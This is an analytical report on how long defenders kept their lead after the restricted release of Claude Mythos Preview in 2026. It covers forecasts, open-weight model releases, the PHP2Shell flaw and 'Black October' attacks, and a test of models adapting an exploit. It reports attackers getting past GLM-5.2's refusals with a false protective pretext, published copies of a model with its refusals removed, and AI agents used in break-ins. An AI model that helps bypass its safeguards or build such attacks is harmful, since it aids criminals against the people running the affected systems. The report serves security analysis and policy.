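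Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a related system, Scientist AI, in 2025. One part would develop theories to explain data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would give uncertainty estimates. The system would have no goals and would take no actions in the world. Bengio and colleagues want to use it for research and as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's proposed action would cause harm.

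The Scientist AI proposal mainly addresses the danger of AI systems that pursue their own goals. It does less to stop people with harmful goals, because an attacker could still use a system that only answers questions to find out which mutation defeats a vaccine. The guardrail could block such questions, but only while the developer controls access. Defenders would therefore need to get access to a Scientist AI before others do, as they would with any other strong predictor.

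To keep its head start, the developer has to protect more than the weights. Chai-1 matched AlphaFold 3 while AlphaFold 3's weights were still private, so a detailed description of the method can be enough to end a lead within months. The developer also has to protect unpublished training data and the answers to dangerous questions, such as a list of mutations that defeat a vaccine, because an attacker who has the list does not need the model. The Microsoft researchers published their main findings only after the fix was available, and left the most sensitive data with an outside organisation that vets anyone who requests it.

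Once suppliers have installed a screening fix, its developers can describe the problem it fixes in general terms, but a list of dangerous mutations should stay secret until people have an updated vaccine, which could take more than a year. Meanwhile, outside scientists cannot check the predictions or use them for their own vaccines, so the model's developer needs to involve vaccine makers and public laboratories from the beginning.

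## How long the lead lasted after Claude Mythos Preview

Nobody can yet check the biology estimates against real events, but events in 2026 allowed a test for hacking. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, and several people predicted how soon others would have a similar model. By the end of August, anyone could download a model that built exploits about as well on one benchmark. In October there was an unusual run of serious vulnerabilities and attacks.

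### Mythos Preview in April

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had also combined several flaws into a single attack. By late May, the partners in Project Glasswing had used it to find many flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the network code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security (SecureWorld's *Alert*).

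AISI's tests supported a good part of this. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attacks on both of AISI's simulated networks. It finished the 32-step attack on "The Last Ones" in six of ten runs, against three of ten for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). In February AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models far exceeded that trend. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

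The tests showed only that the model could exploit poorly protected systems, as AISI acknowledged.

### The forecasts

Anthropic forecast in its April announcement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", potentially to people with no commitment to using them safely, but it gave no date. This would happen when a developer has a similar model and does not keep effective safeguards on it.

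On 4 June Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Strait expected them to match the hacking abilities of Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber within months. He was describing the gap at the time, so using it as a forecast assumes that the gap would be the same for Mythos Preview. On that assumption, counting from 7 April, open models would catch up between 7 September and 7 November.

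The assessments that CSIS summarised are instead about when China would have such a model, whether or not anyone publishes it. CSIS wrote after the executive order of 2 June, so "slightly less than a year" runs to about the middle of 2027. The other possibility, that China already has the capability, is almost impossible to check from outside.

In June, Tang Jie of Z.ai predicted more specifically that his company would probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Anthropic had released Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos, with safeguards on 9 June. Also in June, another Chinese company, 360 Technology, said it had already built its own version of Mythos.

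Extrapolating the trend that Epoch AI measured puts an open-weight match about 12 months after Mythos Preview, in April 2027, which is later than Strait or Tang expected. Epoch AI's interval gives a range from December 2026 to October 2027.

### Who released what

The table counts months from 7 April, when Glasswing's members got the model.

| Date (2026) | Release | Months after 7 April | Type |
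|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 | Under 1 | Closed |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 2.1 | Closed |
| June | GLM-5.2 | 2 to 3 | Open-weight |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 3 | Closed |
| 16 July, weights on 27 July | Kimi K3 | 3.3, weights at 3.6 | Open-weight |
| 14 August, weights two weeks later | GLM-5.3 | 4.2, weights at 4.7 | Open-weight |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | About 5 | Closed |
| By late October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 6 to 7 | Open-weight |
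| By 11 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 7 | Closed |
| November | GLM-5.4 | 7 to 8 | Open-weight |

Closed rivals came first, as they usually do, but the open-weight releases are the ones that could end the lead against ordinary criminals.

Frontier models also kept improving while open-weight developers caught up. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, while Z.ai claimed 54.4% for GLM-5.3, which had come out only weeks earlier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by 11 November Claude Fable 5.2 held the record on Epoch AI's general index, with 174 points. Defenders who could use these models therefore had a new lead on harder tasks, even as their lead on the April capability was ending.

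### How the forecasts did

Whether the others had caught up by December depends on which evidence one accepts. A developer's own benchmark claims come first, outside tests come later, and proof that attackers are using the capability comes last.

| Forecast | Expected | By the developer's claim | By outside tests | By attackers' use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | "Not long" | Came true on 14 August, but no date to score | Came true for exploit building | No confirmed case |
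| Strait, June | 7 September to 7 November | Over three weeks early | Ten days early for exploit building, not met for long attacks | No confirmed case |
| CSIS, summer | Already, or by mid-2027 | Met | Met for exploit building | No confirmed case |
| Tang, June | End of 2026 | Met on one of two tests | Unclear | Does not apply |
| Epoch AI's trend plus five months | April 2027 | Almost eight months early | Over seven months early for exploit building, otherwise open | No confirmed case |

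Z.ai's claim came 129 days after 7 April. Axios reported that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but trailed both on ExploitBench. Tang's prediction therefore came true on the easier of the two tests. The CyberGym score was unconfirmed at first, and four days after the launch the article *GLM-5.3* found that it was missing from the benchmark maintainers' leaderboard. Z.ai has not got much further since, because its next flagship, GLM-5.5, may not come out until 2027.

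Outside tests confirmed that GLM-5.3 can build exploits. In Anthropic's tests, it produced about as many complete exploits as Mythos Preview. Kumari adds that researchers working with GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and chained them into an attack that reads files from a visitor's computer. Anthropic published these findings on 29 September and concluded that the models it had warned about "have now arrived". The company had little reason to exaggerate this, since it meant that its own head start was over.

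The ability became public when the weights came out, about 143 days after 7 April. Strait's window opened ten days later, so his figure slightly overestimated defenders' lead in exploit building. The date extrapolated from Epoch AI's trend was more than seven months too late, and even the early end of its range was too late. The extrapolation assumed that open-weight developers would close the extra gap only at the speed of the general trend, but Z.ai had trained its model specifically for this kind of work.

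Irregular's October test suggests that the lead lasted longer on long attacks. Vals AI's November test of a DeepSeek model suggests otherwise, but it was too small to settle the question.

Epoch AI's hacking index does not settle whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months. Counting back that far from GLM-5.3's release gives a date well before Mythos Preview came out. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from 23 October, which gives late March to late April. Mythos Preview came out in the middle of that period, so by their count GLM-5.3 was level with it or just below.

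There is no confirmed public case of attackers using an open-weight model with Mythos Preview's abilities. By June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's refusals, and some needed only to say that they wanted to protect their own company. But Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint Security told Axios that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs in circulation weren't very good. The October events are the best place to look for evidence that this has changed.

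### PHP2Shell

Security practitioners began calling the month "Black October" after 21 October, when PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together named PHP2Shell. PHP runs on about 70% of the websites whose programming language is known. The flaws affect every PHP version released since 2012, and an attacker can exploit them without an account on the target.

The attack makes a web request use up PHP's memory while PHP is halfway through building a piece of data. PHP then abandons the request and cleans up as though the data were complete. An attacker who controls the leftover bytes can first read parts of the server's memory and then use that information to make the cleanup run a command. The attacker has to work out the server's exact version and build of PHP, so an exploit that works on one server often fails on another.

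AI clearly contributed to the discovery. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google-owned Wiz used its own models. Both reported their findings in August. But people had suggested such an attack was possible as early as 2004, and Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying problem for two years without seeing it as urgent. The AI tools mainly added a working attack, and Mythos Preview had stood out for its ability to build these.

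The defenders' secrecy broke down at the very end. Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, from a company that filters web traffic, gives the sequence in UTC:

- On 20 October at about 15:00, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate on forums, without technical details.
- At 19:30 the PHP maintainers announced the coming fix and brought it forward by a day.
- At about 20:00 Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread.
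- On 21 October at 03:59, Fastly saw the first scanning tool that carried the name PHP2Shell.
- At 14:00 the fixes came out. More than 100 internet addresses had used such tools by then.

Someone may have known even earlier, because Amazon found that one of its honeypots, decoy servers meant to attract attackers, had recorded an attempt on 17 October. Amazon does not know how the sender got the information (Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*). The sender may have discovered it independently with another AI model, or it may have leaked, and no public evidence favours either explanation.

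After the release, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaw. Such totals are a poor measure of the number of attackers. About a third of the requests that Fastly recorded from tools named after the flaw carried labels presenting them as defensive checks. On 23 October, Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* reported that security companies had not yet confirmed a successful attack, although some 34.4 million PHP installations remained vulnerable.

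The first proof came a day later, when Adel Karimi of the search company Perplexity recorded 35 successful command executions on three honeypots, Clubic's *PHP2Shell* reports. He had set up these decoy servers to make attacks easier, so this proved only that the method worked. On 26 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting.

The security firm Dream later reported that Chinese attackers had started probing on 23 October, two days after the fix, and had broken into 25 servers, some of them linked to the US government. The targets were Palo Alto Networks firewalls running old software. The attackers combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw that had been public since May, and the whole sequence took under 15 minutes. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) describes the attack as not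 automated. The count may grow, because confirmed break-ins usually surface weeks or months later, according to Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*.

### The other October events

Much of what people listed under "Black October" was disclosure by defenders, and a newly disclosed flaw hasn't necessarily been attacked, as Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out. One of the listed break-ins, at the maker of the program AOMEI Backupper, happened between April and July. The table separates disclosures from attacks and gives the evidence for a link to AI. Most of the entries come from Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*, Wilson's *What happened in Black October?* (2026), and Sundararajan.

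| Event | Kind | Evidence of a link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell found | Disclosure | Strong: the finders name their tools, all closed models |
| PHP2Shell used against firewalls | Attack | None |
| Fix for a GitLab flaw of the highest severity | Disclosure | Good: the finder had access to frontier models |
| Over 1,400 fixes in one Microsoft update | Disclosure | Moderate: Claude apparently helped to find many of them |
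| Break-ins at more than 100 companies | Attack | Moderate: Reuters reported that a criminal used autonomous AI agents |
| Attacks on hundreds of organisations with a tool named ARTEX | Attack | Good: Microsoft described the tool as AI |
| Malicious version of LiteLLM, software that connects programs to AI models | Attack | None: AI software was the target |
| French supermarkets' refrigeration | Attack | Speculation only |
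| $6.3 billion stolen from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance | Attack | None: observers blame a North Korean group |

In the refrigeration case, for example, the link to AI is weak because nobody has confirmed that the attackers used it. But researchers at the security company Claroty used AI to build working exploits for the same systems in 28 minutes for about $6, so the attackers could easily have done the same.

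As the Center for AI Safety describes them, neither the Reuters report nor Microsoft's names the model behind the attacks. These two cases are the most likely to involve open-weight models, because a developer can see and stop an attacker who uses its own service. This is an inference, and attackers do use closed models, as in the 2025 espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent. Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike, whom Wilson quotes, says AI has given attackers speed and persistence but no new methods.

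### Whether open-weight models could have done it

In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, the security company Hacktron tested whether open-weight models could have turned PHP2Shell into a mass attack. It gave five models the same working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a different, realistic server that they could reach only over the web.

| Model | Type | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
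| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed | Succeeded | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Succeeded | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | Worked only on a local copy | Over 20 h | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | Failed at the first step | Over 20 h | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | Failed at the first step | Over 18 h | $120 |

Hacktron suggests that this gap helped prevent the mass break-ins that many people expected. It adds that the difficulty of selling stolen data and the risk of prison probably helped too. Its researchers had also tried open-weight models on other difficult exploits and found them of little use. They note that almost every celebrated exploit of the period came from people with access to frontier models.

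The test is informative because it used a real flaw and a real target, but it had only one target and one reported result per model. If GLM-5.3 had a 10% chance of succeeding in each attempt, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts, for about $530 in total, would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The Dream report also suggests that skilled people managed the adaptation within days. Defenders may therefore still have had a lead over less skilled attackers in October, although they had already lost it against a well-organised group.

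### What the episode means for the lead

A few weeks before Black October, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, had argued that the fears of April were exaggerated. He wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk. As evidence, he cited GLM-5.3, which had crossed the same threshold and been public for over a month without obvious damage. He was answering people such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that such a model in criminal hands "would be an actual disaster".

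Lambert (2026) revisited his argument on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He largely stands by it but is nervous about it, and says he is not a security expert. He expects the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software, and he now doubts that "fine" is the right word for that. He also now gives more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability. He points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. For instance, the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 does nothing until somebody sets up a malicious website and victims visit it.

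In these passages, Lambert does not discuss how defenders' head start weakens his comparison. GLM-5.3's weights came out after defenders had been repairing software with Mythos Preview for almost five months, and Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of bugs by then. The calm in September is evidence about releasing such a model after a head start, but much weaker evidence about releasing it in April with none. GLM-5.3 was also weaker than Mythos Preview on long attacks, so its release was a milder test than an accidental release of Mythos Preview would have been.

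*A year to fix security*, a September post on the blog jyn.dev, takes a much more alarmed view. It starts from the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which runs on hardware costing roughly $5,000 to $15,000. One user got about 20 tokens a second from a graphics card that cost some $6,000, and others had already published a copy of the model with the refusals removed. Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-12-month hardware delay assumed a card costing about $2,000, so the delay is considerably shorter for anyone who can spend more. The post argues that attackers can now run such a model continuously against real services, and predicts an open model as good as GPT-6 Astra by about September 2027.

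The post acknowledges that an altered model might be worse at tasks it was not trained for, and that a person might still be needed to turn a general instruction into a working exploit. Hacktron's results suggest that the second caveat matters, at least for difficult flaws, since even the full GLM-5.3 could not adapt an exploit it was given. But the post's practical advice doesn't depend on the exact date. It says that finding flaws has become cheap but fixing them has not, so governments should pay for repairing flaws and installing the fixes, and set deadlines for both. It also says that banning the weights would achieve little because copies would reappear elsewhere.

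Industry leaders gave similar warnings that week. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he no longer expected anyone to fix all the bugs (UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026)). Both companies sell models to defenders, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about their tone.

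The October disclosures can also be read as defenders using their lead. Researchers with early or vetted access found the PHP and GitLab flaws and reported them privately, and Microsoft shipped the largest update in its history. To Lambert, reports that emergency response teams are overstretched also look like "the system working". The PHP case supports this reading up to the day of the fix, since defenders had a working attack in August and the first known break-ins came after 21 October.

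The lead was much less useful to the people who run the software. Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of PHP installations were on versions that no longer get support, and the fixes of 21 October covered only versions 8.2 to 8.5. Volunteers and Linux distributors had to adapt the fixes for other versions. Administrators who had updated promptly had to update again by the time Uganda's computer emergency response team, CERT.UG, listed phpAfterShell, a related flaw that the October fix does not remove. The PHP Foundation maintains the language with one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.
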